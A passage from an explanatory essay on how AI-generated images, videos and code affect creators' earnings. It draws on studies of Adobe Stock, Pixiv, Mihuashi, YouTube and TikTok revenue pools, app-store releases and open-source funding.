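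The number of images competing for those licences has grown very fast. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports counts by the blogger Robert Kneschke, who found 313 million AI images and 342 million others on Adobe Stock in April 2025. AI images made up 48% of the total, up from 2.5% two years earlier. Adobe disputed the percentage.

Kneschke's counts also suggest that few human-made images were being added. In May 2023, he found 8.5 million AI images, or 2.5% of the library, which implies about 330 million other images. Over the next two years, the number of other images grew by only about 10 million, while the number of AI images grew by more than 300 million. Deletions could account for part of this difference.

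Human contributors also waited in the same queue. In 2025, Adobe Stock sometimes took more than two months to publish a new image, up from a few days before, and many photographers said it was rejecting far more of their work as too similar to existing images. In May 2025, Adobe introduced weekly upload limits based on a contributor's past acceptance rate and sales. It also caps how many items a contributor can have awaiting review. In September 2026, Adobe's submission rules still allowed AI illustrations if the contributor labelled them.

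### How crowded search results reduce sales

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, set out a simple model of such a market. Each seller decides whether to make an image and whether to use AI. Buyers decide whether a search is worth their time, look at one image at random and buy it if they like it enough. The platform fixes the price. Let B be the number of buyers who search, h the chance that a buyer likes a human-made image, and N and G the numbers of human-made and AI images. Then

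expected sales of one human-made image = B × h / (N + G)

The number of AI works matters in an image marketplace, unlike in a royalty pool, because an AI image that nobody buys can still take up buyers' attention when they search.

Suppose 1,000 buyers search among 100 human-made images, and each buyer has a 25% chance of buying one. Each image sells 2.5 times on average. AI sellers then add 100 images that buyers like equally well, and the wider choice raises the number of buyers to 1,500. Total sales rise from 250 to 375, but average sales per human-made image fall to about 1.9. Human sellers would keep their sales only if the number of buyers doubled.

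If buyers like the AI images much less, the market can shrink. If the chance of buying an AI image is 5%, the average search now succeeds 15% of the time, and some buyers stop coming. If 800 buyers remain, total sales fall to 120, and each human-made image sells once. Goldberg and Lam call this congestion.

The outcome therefore depends on both the cost and the quality of AI images. If they are cheap and at least as good as human-made ones, total sales grow but each image sells less often. If their quality advantage is large relative to their cost advantage, they can attract enough buyers to raise sales per image, even for the remaining human sellers. But AI images are then also more likely to replace human-made ones entirely.

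Assuming that buyers search at random overstates the harm from bad images, because platforms rank results by relevance and sometimes by quality, and buyers can judge dozens of thumbnails at a glance.

### A marketplace that opened some markets to AI

Goldberg and Lam tested these possibilities on a large stock-image platform that they don't name. In December 2022, the platform announced that it would let artists sell AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It still barred AI images that show real brands or are meant for news.

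The economists treated each narrow search term, such as "tennis ball", as a market. They collected about 3.3 million images in 1,841 markets, 395 of which were for brands such as Starbucks. They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period:

effect of the policy = change in markets open to AI − change in brand markets

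Anything that affects the whole platform equally, such as a change in its advertising, cancels out. The two groups had followed similar trends before the announcement.

An image counts as AI if the artist used a generative model for any part of it, so the AI group includes partly human work. The labels are probably fairly accurate, because the platform suspends artists who hide their use of AI and pays the same rate for both kinds of image.

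Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates.

| Outcome | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

If these averages described a single market, customers who used to buy 100 new images would now buy 182, with 72 human-made and 110 AI-generated. Human-made images would have lost 28 sales, so about a quarter of the AI sales would have replaced human-made ones and the rest would be additional.

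AI images would thus make up about 60% of sales of new images, a far larger share than AI tracks have of streaming payouts, partly because customers choose images differently from music. Someone who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car has no favourite artist to look for and can see at once whether an image will do.

Sales of human-made images fell by more than their number did, so each new one sold about 15% less often (0.72 / 0.85 = 0.85). Sales per artist hardly changed, because the number of artists working without AI fell as much as their sales. But artists who stayed may have lost income. The rise in quality suggests that weaker artists left, in which case those who stayed had previously sold more than average. Artists who switched entirely to AI also count as having left.

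Competition can't explain the whole decline. In the 2025 version of the study, the number of new human-made images had already fallen by 14% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, compared with 20% afterwards. Some artists apparently left because they disliked the policy or expected it to hurt them. Others may have moved from open markets to brand markets, which would exaggerate the difference between the two. When Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to brand markets whose images least resembled those in the open markets, the decline after the policy started was 13% instead of 20%.

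The sales data show only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times, so a photograph with 500 licences counts the same as one with a single licence. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of lost royalties.

### What buyers gained

Buyers purchased 82% more new images under the same pricing policy, which is good evidence that many of them found AI images useful. The increase also means that congestion didn't shrink this market overall.

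The evidence on quality is weaker. Goldberg and Lam trained a model to predict from an image's appearance and tags whether it would sell, using only images from before the policy. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model ranked the one that had sold higher about 72% of the time. A high score means that an image resembles what used to sell. The score doesn't measure originality, which matters to buyers who want a picture that their competitors haven't used. Still, the result differs from the one for books, where AI text was associated with lower reader ratings.

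Goldberg and Lam's findings on variety changed between versions of their paper. In 2025, they reported that AI had increased variety by 28% to 35%. In the 2026 version, they instead found that AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of content, which may limit their value to buyers, and that artists working without AI have moved into niches.

Working in a niche protects creators only partly. In the 2025 version, the number of new human-made images fell by 13% in smaller markets and 25% in larger ones. But total uploads grew faster in the smaller markets, by about 160% compared with 85%, and the share of new human-made images that sold fell further there.

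The gain to buyers and the loss to human artists are both credible, but the gain doesn't make up for the loss because it goes to different people. Higher total sales benefit the platform and the artists who sell AI images, while photographers who don't use AI get none of the extra money. Buyers may also lose later if fewer people take original photographs, but the study doesn't measure this.

### Lost attention on Pixiv

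Many illustrators post their work online for free and earn money from the audience it attracts. On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art with more than 100 million registered users, illustrators sell subscriptions to extra work, accept paid requests and advertise printed books. Pixiv earns money from advertising, premium memberships and a 10% commission on the subscriptions and requests. It can therefore profit from AI posts that bring in more visitors, even if human artists lose part of their audience.

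*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines what happened after the company NovelAI launched an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were. The generator couldn't reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same in every panel, as comics require. The economists therefore compared about 675,000 established illustrators with 60,000 established comic artists.

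Illustrators posted 10.1% less than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as comic artists' output. The drop was 11.3% when counting only posts made without AI. Comic artists serve as the baseline, so the study can't measure any drop in their own posting. If the generator also discouraged some of them from posting, the true effect on illustrators was larger.

The decline was greater among illustrators with more to lose. Those who usually linked to sites where they sold their work posted 14.3% less, compared with 9.4% for the others. The most prolific 1% posted about 15% less, while the least prolific half posted about 7% more, perhaps because some used AI for sketches or details. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier studies found declines of 21% to 38% but looked at professional and popular artists, so they may overstate the effect on artists as a whole.

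Pixiv users save posts they like as bookmarks. After the launch, human-made illustrations received around 30% fewer bookmarks per month than if they had followed the trend for comics. Users can bookmark as many posts as they like, so the number of bookmarks isn't fixed like a royalty pool. But they have limited time to browse, and AI posts were taking up more of what they saw. AI illustrations also appealed to many users, receiving an average of 63 bookmarks a month in their first few months, compared with 75 for human-made ones.

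If AI posts caused the loss, it should be larger where there were more of them. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing franchises such as *Pokémon* and *Genshin Impact*. For each one, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. They estimate that a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per post than one with no AI posts. For uploads, the difference was only about 7% and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.075). The evidence that AI posts drew attention away is therefore stronger than the evidence that this made artists post less.

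Illustrators also changed what they drew. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags were most popular with AI users began to avoid those tags, and illustrators who drew the franchises with the most AI images spread their work over more franchises. This resembles the move into niches on the stock-image platform.

The study has no data on income, and a 30% loss of bookmarks does not necessarily mean a 30% loss of subscribers. It also covers only the first six months. In May 2023, Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers can filter out AI images. Better image models may also have since made comics easier to generate.

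### Commissioned art in China

*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies commissioned drawings on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers post a job with a price range and choose among the artists who offer to do it. On 6 October 2022, hackers leaked NovelAI's image model, which let people in China generate anime pictures for free. The paper compares full-length drawings of anime characters, which the model could make, with wallpapers, which the researchers thought it couldn't make well.

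The researchers report that the average price of character drawings fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These percentages can't all be right, because revenue is the average price times the number of orders, and the reported changes in price and orders would cut revenue by 20% (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80). The researchers estimated changes in logarithms and read them as percentages, which works only for small changes. Converted properly, their estimates are a 47% fall in price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue.

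Even the corrected figures are early and weak evidence. They measure price by the lowest amount a customer offered, and they include jobs that no artist completed. For completed jobs, the price fell by 39% and revenue roughly doubled. The study compares only two kinds of art, so it can't separate the leak's effect from that of any other event that affected character drawings or wallpapers that autumn.

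The average price fell partly because most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use. The price of commercial orders changed little, so an artist doing the same commercial jobs as before may have lost almost nothing.

Whether artists were better off also depends on how long each drawing took. For completed jobs, they made about 3.2 times as many drawings for twice the money. If a drawing took as long as before, they earned 39% less per hour. Their hourly earnings rose only if AI or simpler requests cut the time per drawing by more than 39%.

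### Which artists could use the tools

On Mihuashi, artists who had registered before the leak completed 97% of the orders that followed it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that established artists gained most and should adopt AI. But the study doesn't record who used AI, so it can't show whether artists who refused to use it gained or lost. It also ends less than five months after the leak, which left newcomers little time to build a reputation.

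Illustrators who joined Pixiv after NovelAI's launch posted almost 90% of the site's AI content. The AI users among them uploaded about 15 posts a month, roughly ten times as many as established illustrators. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched to posting mainly AI work, although a NovelAI subscription cost as little as $10 a month. Those who switched tended to be newer to the site and more prolific than those who didn't. These figures leave out artists who used AI only for sketches or corrections.

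The stock-image platform was probably somewhere in between. By the latest estimates, roughly half the active artists in the open markets sold only AI images, but the figures don't show how many had sold photographs before. The rules also limited where AI was useful. Artists couldn't use it for brand images, and they needed legal permission from any recognisable person they depicted.

So price was not the main barrier. A commissioned artist can use AI for part of a job and still offer what the customer is paying for, including revisions. An illustrator whose followers value hand-drawn work may lose them by switching to AI. A stock photographer can switch more easily because buyers seldom care who made an image. But the photographer then competes with everyone else who can write a prompt.

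### Whether the middle of the market disappeared

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, predict that AI will drive out work of middling quality. In their model, AI produces work up to a certain quality at almost no cost, while the cost of human work rises ever faster with quality. An illustrator whose work is only slightly better than AI's must charge for many hours of labour, but customers will pay only a little extra for it, so nobody produces work just above AI's limit. Some creators leave, others use AI, and the most skilled continue to work by hand at a much higher standard.

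The model also includes a cost of searching through AI content, which every buyer bears:

search cost = β × ln(1 + η × D)

Here D is the amount of AI content, β is how much the clutter bothers buyers, and η is a scaling factor. If β is small, more AI content always makes buyers and sellers better off in total. If β is large, the benefit eventually turns into a loss, because some people who would have paid for excellent human work give up searching.

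These results come from theory and a simulation of 50 human creators, not from market data. The researchers chose settings under which only some of the creators would survive, so the simulation can't show how likely that outcome is.

The image studies don't show a missing middle. On the stock-image platform, the weakest human artists seem to have left, which fits the theory but would also happen if AI replaced the cheapest work. On Pixiv, the most prolific illustrators cut back most, but the number of posts doesn't measure quality. On Mihuashi, cheap orders multiplied and commercial ones held steady, but these results don't show what happened to work of middling quality. Testing for a missing middle would require counting human-made images at each level of quality before and after AI arrived, and looking for a gap just above the best that AI could do.

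### When customers generate their own images

Goldberg and Lam's data end in 2024, and their assumption that few customers would make their own images instead of licensing them now looks doubtful. In a forum post, *Adobe's AI tool is destroying its own stock photo business*, Pieter12 quotes Adobe's David Wadhwani telling investors in early 2026 that "our traditional stock business saw a steeper decline than we expected". Schonauer (2026), in *State of the Art*, reports that 247 Wall Street blamed Firefly, Adobe's own image generator. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither separates Firefly's effect from other reasons for the decline.

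If customers generate their own pictures, contributors who upload AI images lose sales along with photographers. Both can still earn money when their work is used to train the generator. Adobe is paying a yearly bonus for the fourth time to contributors whose work it used to train Firefly. The latest bonus depends on which of a contributor's items, including AI-generated ones, Adobe considered for training between June 2025 and June 2026, and on how many licences those items sold in that period. If Firefly reduces the number of licences sold, contributors could lose income from both sales and the bonus unless Adobe pays more per licence.

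## Video and advertising revenue shares

A new upload reduces what existing creators earn from long YouTube videos only if it takes their viewers or lowers what advertisers pay. Suppose a video gets 100,000 views in a month and brings in $8 of net advertising revenue per thousand views. It earns $800, and YouTube pays the creator 55%, or $440. If AI videos draw away a tenth of those views, the creator gets $396. If advertising prices also fall by 5%, the creator gets about $376.

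AI videos lower advertising prices only if total viewing grows faster than advertisers' budgets, or if advertisers become wary of the site hosting the videos. Videos that merely replace other viewing add no advertising space. YouTube warns creators that everyone's earnings suffer when advertisers lose trust.

### How the Shorts pool works

Ads in the Shorts feed run between videos, so YouTube can't assign an ad's revenue to one creator. Instead, it adds up the revenue for each country and divides it among creators according to their share of views. In YouTube's own example, Shorts in one country get 100 million views in a month and bring in £100,000. After £10,000 for music licensing, the pool is £90,000. A creator with 1 million of those views is allocated 1% of the pool, or £900, and keeps 45% of that, or £405.

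Now suppose AI-generated Shorts attract 25 million extra views while advertisers spend the same amount and music takes the same share. The creator still has a million views, but they are now 0.8% of the total and earn £324, a fifth less than before.

Unlike extra listening on a music subscription, extra scrolling through Shorts can bring in more money because it makes room for more ads. If advertising revenue also rose by 25%, the creator would again earn £405. AI Shorts therefore dilute the pool only when they bring in less revenue per view than other Shorts.

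Demonetising the AI Shorts would remove the reason to upload more of them, but it would not give the creator back the lost money. YouTube leaves the revenue from unpaid channels' views out of the pool and either keeps it or spends it on music licensing. In the example, AI Shorts have a fifth of the 125 million views, so the pool would shrink from £90,000 to £72,000. The creator would have 1% of the remaining views and would still earn £324.

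YouTube's subscription revenue is closer to a music royalty pool, because subscribers pay the same fee however much they watch. From February 2027, YouTube will put 30% of net revenue from Premium, its ad-free subscription, into a pool divided by watch time and views. If $10 of net revenue adds $3 to the pool and all of that goes to long videos, their creators keep 55% of the $3, or $1.65. If subscribers watched AI videos on top of everything else, other creators would get less of that $1.65.

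### TikTok's Creator Fund

Before AI video was common, TikTok paid creators from a fixed pool. Tubefilter's *Hank Green Has A Problem With TikTok’s Creator Fund* (2022) reports that the fund paid creators in the United States $200 million a year, regardless of what TikTok earned. Green, a video maker with 6.3 million TikTok followers, said his pay had dropped from 5 cents per thousand views in 2020 to 2.5 cents by early 2022, while his audience grew. He blamed the drop on the same money being split across more creators and views.

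TikTok didn't publish its formula, and Green was guessing when he said it divided the fund by watch time. If his rates were typical, the fund was paying for about 11 billion views a day at first and 22 billion later. But they may not have been typical, since several other creators told Tubefilter (2020) in October 2020 that they were already getting only two to four cents.

The fund may not have stayed fixed, either. According to Engadget's *Why TikTok stars are criticizing its creator fund*, TikTok said in 2021 that it would increase the US fund to $1 billion over three years, but it didn't disclose how much it had paid out. If the $1 billion were split evenly, it would come to about $333 million a year. Pay per view would still have halved if paid views had grown to 3.3 times their earlier level.

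The size of the fund affected creators' pay more than dilution did. Green estimated from his own advertising campaign that TikTok earned 30 to 60 cents per thousand views. A 55% share like YouTube's would have paid creators at least 16 cents, more than three times even the 5 cents he got at first.

TikTok announced in November 2023 that it was closing the fund, and it moved creators to a separate programme (Fortune, 2023). According to an unofficial estimate in NGPF's *Question of the Day* (2026), the newer programme pays about 40 cents to $1 per thousand views, or 16 to 40 times what Green was getting in 2022.

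### How much AI video people see

The most widely quoted counts of AI video come from Kapwing, which makes AI-powered video tools, according to The Decoder. For Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, staff opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and looked at the first 500 Shorts it was offered. They classed 104, or 21%, as AI-generated. The report also gives a figure of 33% for "brainrot", its term for compulsive, nonsensical videos, which people can make without AI.

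Kapwing repeated the exercise on TikTok in 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI-generated (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok serves three times as much AI slop as YouTube*). The comparison with YouTube reuses the 104 videos from the 2025 report, so the two platforms were probably sampled at different times.

These tests used one new account on each platform. A service has almost no data on a new user, so what it shows in the first hour may have little in common with what it shows someone who has used it for years. The counts also cover only what the service offered, and people may have watched the AI videos for more or less time than the others.

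In a larger sample, the share of AI videos varied widely by subject. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports that Kapwing examined 10,742 TikTok videos in 20 categories. Children's videos had the highest AI share, at 57%, and 97 of 100 videos under one cartoon hashtag were AI. Drecksler adds that the share was around a third for science, health and history, and below 2% for fashion, music and fitness, where viewers expect to see a real person. An animator who makes cartoons for small children therefore faces far more competition from AI than a fitness instructor does.

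Nobody outside the platforms knows what share of all uploads is AI-generated. Using providers' figures and their own measurements, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measured from the feed* that specialised text-to-video services will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos in 2026. One service, Grok Imagine, accounts for 3.8 billion of them. People upload more than 20 million videos a day to YouTube, or over 7 billion a year. The two totals are not directly comparable, because users discard many generated clips and a single upload can contain dozens of them.

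### What the largest AI channels earn

Kapwing checked the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country and found that 278 of the 15,000 published only AI-generated video, according to *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*. Those 278 channels had more than 63 billion views in total and earned an estimated $117 million a year.

India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, had the most views, at 2.07 billion. Kapwing estimated its annual revenue at $4.25 million. South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom, whose 140 videos typically show pets defeating wild animals, had 2.02 billion views and an estimated $4.04 million in annual revenue.

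The revenue figures are much less reliable than the view counts. Kapwing took them from Social Blade, a statistics site that estimates a revenue range for each channel from its views, and used the middle of the range. The estimates for both channels work out to about $2 per thousand views. Shorts may pay much less. Bandar Apna Dost's views would be worth about £840,000 at 40.5 pence per thousand, the rate in YouTube's made-up example. The estimates are also too high if YouTube wasn't paying these channels.

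Even if accurate, $117 million is only 0.6% of the roughly $20 billion YouTube earned from advertising in 2020, and its ad revenue has grown since. The figure excludes AI channels outside each country's top 100, so it doesn't measure AI's full share of payments. But it suggests that AI video's share of the money is far below its 21% share of the Shorts shown to Kapwing's new account.

Some producers run many channels instead of one large one. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels that covered the war in Ukraine with synthetic presenters, machine-written scripts and invented events. One video falsely reported the complete destruction of the port of Mykolaiv.

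No study has yet identified a causal effect of AI-generated video on human creators' views or earnings. The nearest evidence is from illustration, where Kim and colleagues found that artists who drew the franchises with the most AI-generated images reduced their uploads more than other artists did. A similar study of video could compare channels in heavily affected subjects, such as children's cartoons, with channels in less affected ones, such as fitness, before and after video generators became good enough to compete. It would need view counts from before AI-generated videos became common, and it would have to account for other changes in children's viewing.

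### Whether recommendation can cope

Mass-produced video could hurt human creators even if viewers dislike it, by making it harder for a platform to find good new videos. Zou and Xu simulated this in October 2026 in *After One-Click Video*. They were responding to a new fashion for explainer videos made by a language model, which writes a program to draw each frame. Zou's team used to spend five days on a five-minute science video and could now make three to five a day, or 20 if nobody checked the content.

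In the simulation, a platform shows each new video to 100 people. If enough of them watch it through, it goes to 500 people and then to 2,500. The total number of these trial views is fixed, since people have only so much time. If uploads grow to k times their original number, then

trial viewers per video = original number / k

If uploads increase tenfold but total trial viewing stays the same, the first-round audience for each new video falls from 100 people to 10, and luck has much more influence on which videos advance. The platform could keep 100 viewers per video, but if trials originally took up 10% of people's viewing, they would then take up all of it.

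Mass production also makes good videos a smaller share of uploads, so a smaller share of the videos that pass the trials are good, even when the trials are accurate. Suppose 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones pass. If 5% of uploads are good, about a third of the videos that pass are good. If only 0.05% of uploads are good, fewer than one in 200 of the videos that pass are good.

In the main simulation, 5% of the original uploads are good. The top group consists almost entirely of good videos until uploads have tripled. Good videos' share of the group then drops to about 12% at ten times the original number of uploads, and to 0.1% at a hundred times.

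These results depend heavily on three assumptions:

- Every added video is mediocre. At ten times the uploads, only 0.5% of new videos are good, so a top group that is 12% good is still 24 times better than the average upload. When Zou and Xu let the number of good videos grow as fast as the rest, the top group was about 10% good even at a hundred times the uploads.
- Uploads might grow a hundredfold. That figure comes from what one team could produce, not from any platform's data. In other markets, growth has been much slower. Daily uploads to Deezer roughly doubled between January 2025 and June 2026, and monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly tripled in about three years. The simulated platform still works well at those levels.
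- The platform learns about a video only from trial views. Real platforms can also look at the video itself and at the uploader's record. If a filter removed 90% of the added videos before any trial, a tenfold increase in uploads would become a 1.9-fold one, which the simulated platform could handle. A hundredfold increase would still be about elevenfold after filtering.

When Zou and Xu varied the numbers in their simulation, more uploads always lowered the share of good videos in the top group. When they changed one number at a time, good videos became a minority once uploads reached between about three and forty times the original level. With three numbers changed in the platform's favour, this took between fifty and nearly two hundred times the original uploads. The simulation therefore supports a warning that recommendations would get worse as uploads grow, but it can't be used to predict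 whether or when recommendation would fail.

Realistic growth in uploads does cause trouble if all the added videos are designed to pass the trials. Good videos then make up only about 7% of the top group once uploads have tripled. This result largely follows from assuming that the trials can't detect such videos. Still, uploaders have an obvious incentive to aim for whatever the trials measure, such as a gripping first three seconds.

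Zou and Xu also argue that a platform under this pressure would protect established channels that attract advertisers and give newcomers less of a chance. They didn't simulate that choice, but it is plausible. Most of the harm would then fall on newcomers, whose lost earnings are the hardest to measure because they never had an audience.

### YouTube's rule against mass-produced video

YouTube pays for AI-generated video but not for video that is "mass-produced, generic, repetitive, or manipulative". A creator can be paid for videos that use AI to depict an invented character and story, but YouTube doesn't pay a channel whose videos feel interchangeable, whether or not it used AI. It also doesn't pay channels that use AI personas posing as human experts to give advice on health, law, money or politics.

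YouTube's rule against monetizing repetitive content predates the recent surge in AI-generated content. YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" in July 2025 and reworded it again in July 2026. A spokesperson said of the latest change that "our rules around content monetization have not changed", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). On YouTube's account, any effect on AI channels' income would have to come from stricter enforcement, although news coverage often described the change as a crackdown.

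The rule is hard to enforce because it requires judgement. Deezer can search a recording for traces left by a generator, but YouTube has no such trace to tell a dull template from a creative series. Its reviewers judge whole channels and can't watch every video, so they may focus on a channel's main theme and its newest and most viewed videos. A wrong decision can stop all of a creator's income from YouTube.

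YouTube can also remove channels under its separate spam rules. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in January 2026 that fighting low-quality AI video was a top priority, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). That month, Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI channels on its list no longer had any videos. Net Influencer reports that 11 of them had disappeared and the other five were empty. The 16 channels had 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year, about 8% of Kapwing's $117 million estimate.

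Creator Handbook reports that YouTube cited spam and deceptive practices as the reason for the removals, while The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* attributes them to the payment rule. Spam is the more likely explanation, because the payment rule normally affects only a channel's income and leaves its videos online.

A much larger removal may also have taken place on YouTube. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that led a "major" video platform to terminate 130,000 channels in six months. Google has not confirmed which platform, according to Outlook Respawn.

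The system looks for groups of channels that one person or program seems to control, using technical signals such as the timing of activity. It then checks whether the group's videos share templates and whether its channels upload faster than a person could. A language model decides the clear cases and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. The 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 groups, an average of 2.6 channels per group, so most operators seem to have been small.

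In a longer paper with the same title, Mathur, Liu and colleagues report that when the model automatically found a violation, it was correct 92% to 95% of the time in tests, and that under 1% of decisions were later overturned. The overturn rate could miss mistakes that nobody appealed. The system also targets scams and shocking material, and many of the removed channels may never have qualified for advertising money, so the number of removals is a poor measure of how much income they freed for others.

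The Next Web reports that changes to YouTube's recommendations have also hurt people who make narrated videos without appearing on screen, including some who have never used AI. It gives examples but no count, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

TikTok's known measures on AI content mainly help viewers recognise it and limit how much they see. By January 2026, TikTok had labelled at least 1.3 billion AI clips and was testing a slider that lets people see fewer of them, according to Particle News. Fewer views would reduce AI channels' income, but neither measure stops TikTok from paying for the remaining views.

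### A higher bar for Shorts

A change YouTube plans for February 2027 could affect more people than its rule on mass production. A channel will then earn money from Shorts in a given month only if it had at least 10 million qualifying Shorts views over a recent 90-day period. PPC Land points out that the test recurs, so it also applies to channels that already get paid. Channels that fall short can still earn from long videos, and YouTube promises them new bonuses for reaching certain goals.

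YouTube's announcement doesn't mention AI, and the threshold is poorly suited to stopping mass production because it counts a channel's total views. An uploader whose 1,000 AI-generated Shorts get 10,000 views each within three months will reach the required 10 million, while an animator who spends those months on one Short and gets 5 million views will earn nothing from it. Spotify's threshold applies to each track, so thousands of barely played tracks earn nothing.

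## Software: apps, open source and paid bug reports

Apps earn money from sales, so new ones hurt existing developers only by taking their customers. Most other code earns money less directly. Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and its maintainers, the people who keep it working, often rely for income on users noticing a product or service they sell alongside it. Some projects also pay outsiders to report security flaws. AI has made apps, code and bug reports much easier to produce, but there is stronger evidence of harm to maintainers than to app developers.

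### New apps

Releases on Apple's App Store were falling before AI coding tools became good. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counts 491,000 new apps in 2020, when the pandemic gave developers spare time and raised demand for remote-work and fitness apps. The number fell to 424,000 in 2023, the lowest since 2012, then rose to 448,000 in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025.

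Growth has since sped up. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* cites the research firm Sensor Tower, which counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* cites an Appfigures estimate of a 60% increase for the same quarter, but advises treating such data with caution. TechSpot reports almost 560,000 new apps for the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

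The evidence that AI caused the rise in app releases is mostly about timing. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that releases were nearly flat for three years, then grew 24% in 2025, with December 60% above the previous December. MacStories notes that the surge coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger coding model. The pandemic raised releases to only 16% above their later low. Utilities and productivity apps have also climbed in the ranking of app categories, which is consistent with AI being the cause because small tools are easier to generate than elaborate games.

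But a large number of releases isn't by itself evidence of AI use. Tilley reports that annual releases fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, which implies roughly 880,000 new apps in 2016, far more than in 2025. Only the pace of early 2026, about 1.1 million a year, would exceed the 2016 total.

These counts don't measure income. If customers spent the same total on new apps as before, an 84% rise in releases would cut the average new app's revenue by 46%. If the added apps earned nothing, the average could fall that much without any established developer losing a sale. TechSpot describes most of the new apps as apparently low-quality, so the more likely harm is crowded search results, as with stock images. New developers have no protection from this, while apps with many subscribers have some because those customers have already found them.

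### Tailwind's missing visitors

Tailwind CSS is a free toolkit for styling web pages, with more than 75 million downloads a month. According to Leanware's *Tailwind's AI Crisis*, the company behind it earns its money from a sponsorship programme and from selling lifetime licences to over 500 ready-made page components. Developers used to discover these products while reading Tailwind's documentation. Now they can ask an AI coding agent for a web page, and it writes the Tailwind code without anyone visiting the site.

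The company behind Tailwind laid off three of its four engineers on 6 January 2026, PPC Land reports. Three owners, one engineer and a part-time employee remained, according to The Decoder. Chief executive Adam Wathan wrote that Tailwind was growing faster than ever, but that visits to its documentation had dropped about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80% (Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reproduces the statement). He disclosed the layoffs while declining a request to publish a version of the documentation for language models. That version would have made it even easier to skip the site.

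Visits fell by 40% but revenue fell by 80%, so revenue per visit must have fallen by about two-thirds (0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33). Coding agents can write page components, so some visitors probably no longer needed the paid ones. Lifetime licences made the loss worse because past customers had nothing more to pay, and the company always needed new customers. Sales might have slowed for that reason even without AI.

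### A model of open source without visitors

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of what happens if many projects lose their visitors this way. "Vibe coding" means building software by telling an AI agent what to make. In the model, developers first pay to build a package, a reusable piece of code, without knowing how good it will be. They then release it if they expect enough users to cover the cost of sharing it, which includes documentation and maintenance. Let π be the reward a maintainer gets per user and τ the cost of sharing. Then

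number of shared packages is proportional to π / τ

If a share v of users work through an agent and bring maintainers nothing, the return maintainers get from users, π, falls to (1 − v) of its old level. The number of shared packages falls in proportion, so at v = 70%, 70% of them disappear.

In the model, with the paper's preferred values and v at 70%, the option of using an agent also makes each package 49% more useful on average and lowers the cost of building a new one by 12%. But users lose so much choice that, by the paper's formula, they are about 36% worse off overall. If only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects, more projects get started and users gain.

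The 12% saving offsets only a very small loss of income. Koren and colleagues calculate that the reward per user can fall by at most 11% before fewer people start projects. People who use agents would therefore have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct visitors. If agent users bring in nothing, at least 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on visits, such as grants or companies' support contracts.

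How far to believe the paper's title depends on three assumptions:

- Maintainers live on attention from direct users. Tailwind did, but organisations already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their own employees' time, and that doesn't depend on who reads the documentation. Koren and colleagues think such funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source.
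- Users can't easily replace a lost package with another. If they switched between packages as readily as they switch between working directly and using an agent, the gains and losses would cancel out. The researchers had no estimate for open source, so they borrowed one from a study of video games. They expect packages to be harder to replace than games, which would make the losses larger.
- AI doesn't reduce the cost of sharing. If agents took over enough documentation and maintenance to cut τ by 70% too, the number of shared packages would stay the same, and by the paper's formulas users would be about as well off as before.

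The paper's evidence is strongest on the first step, that people consult AI instead of public sources. It cites a study that found a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, within six months of ChatGPT's release. The paper has no data showing that developers now release fewer packages.

### A reward formula that people farmed

As a remedy, Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how much agents use each package. This royalty pool would give people the same reasons to cheat as those in music do.

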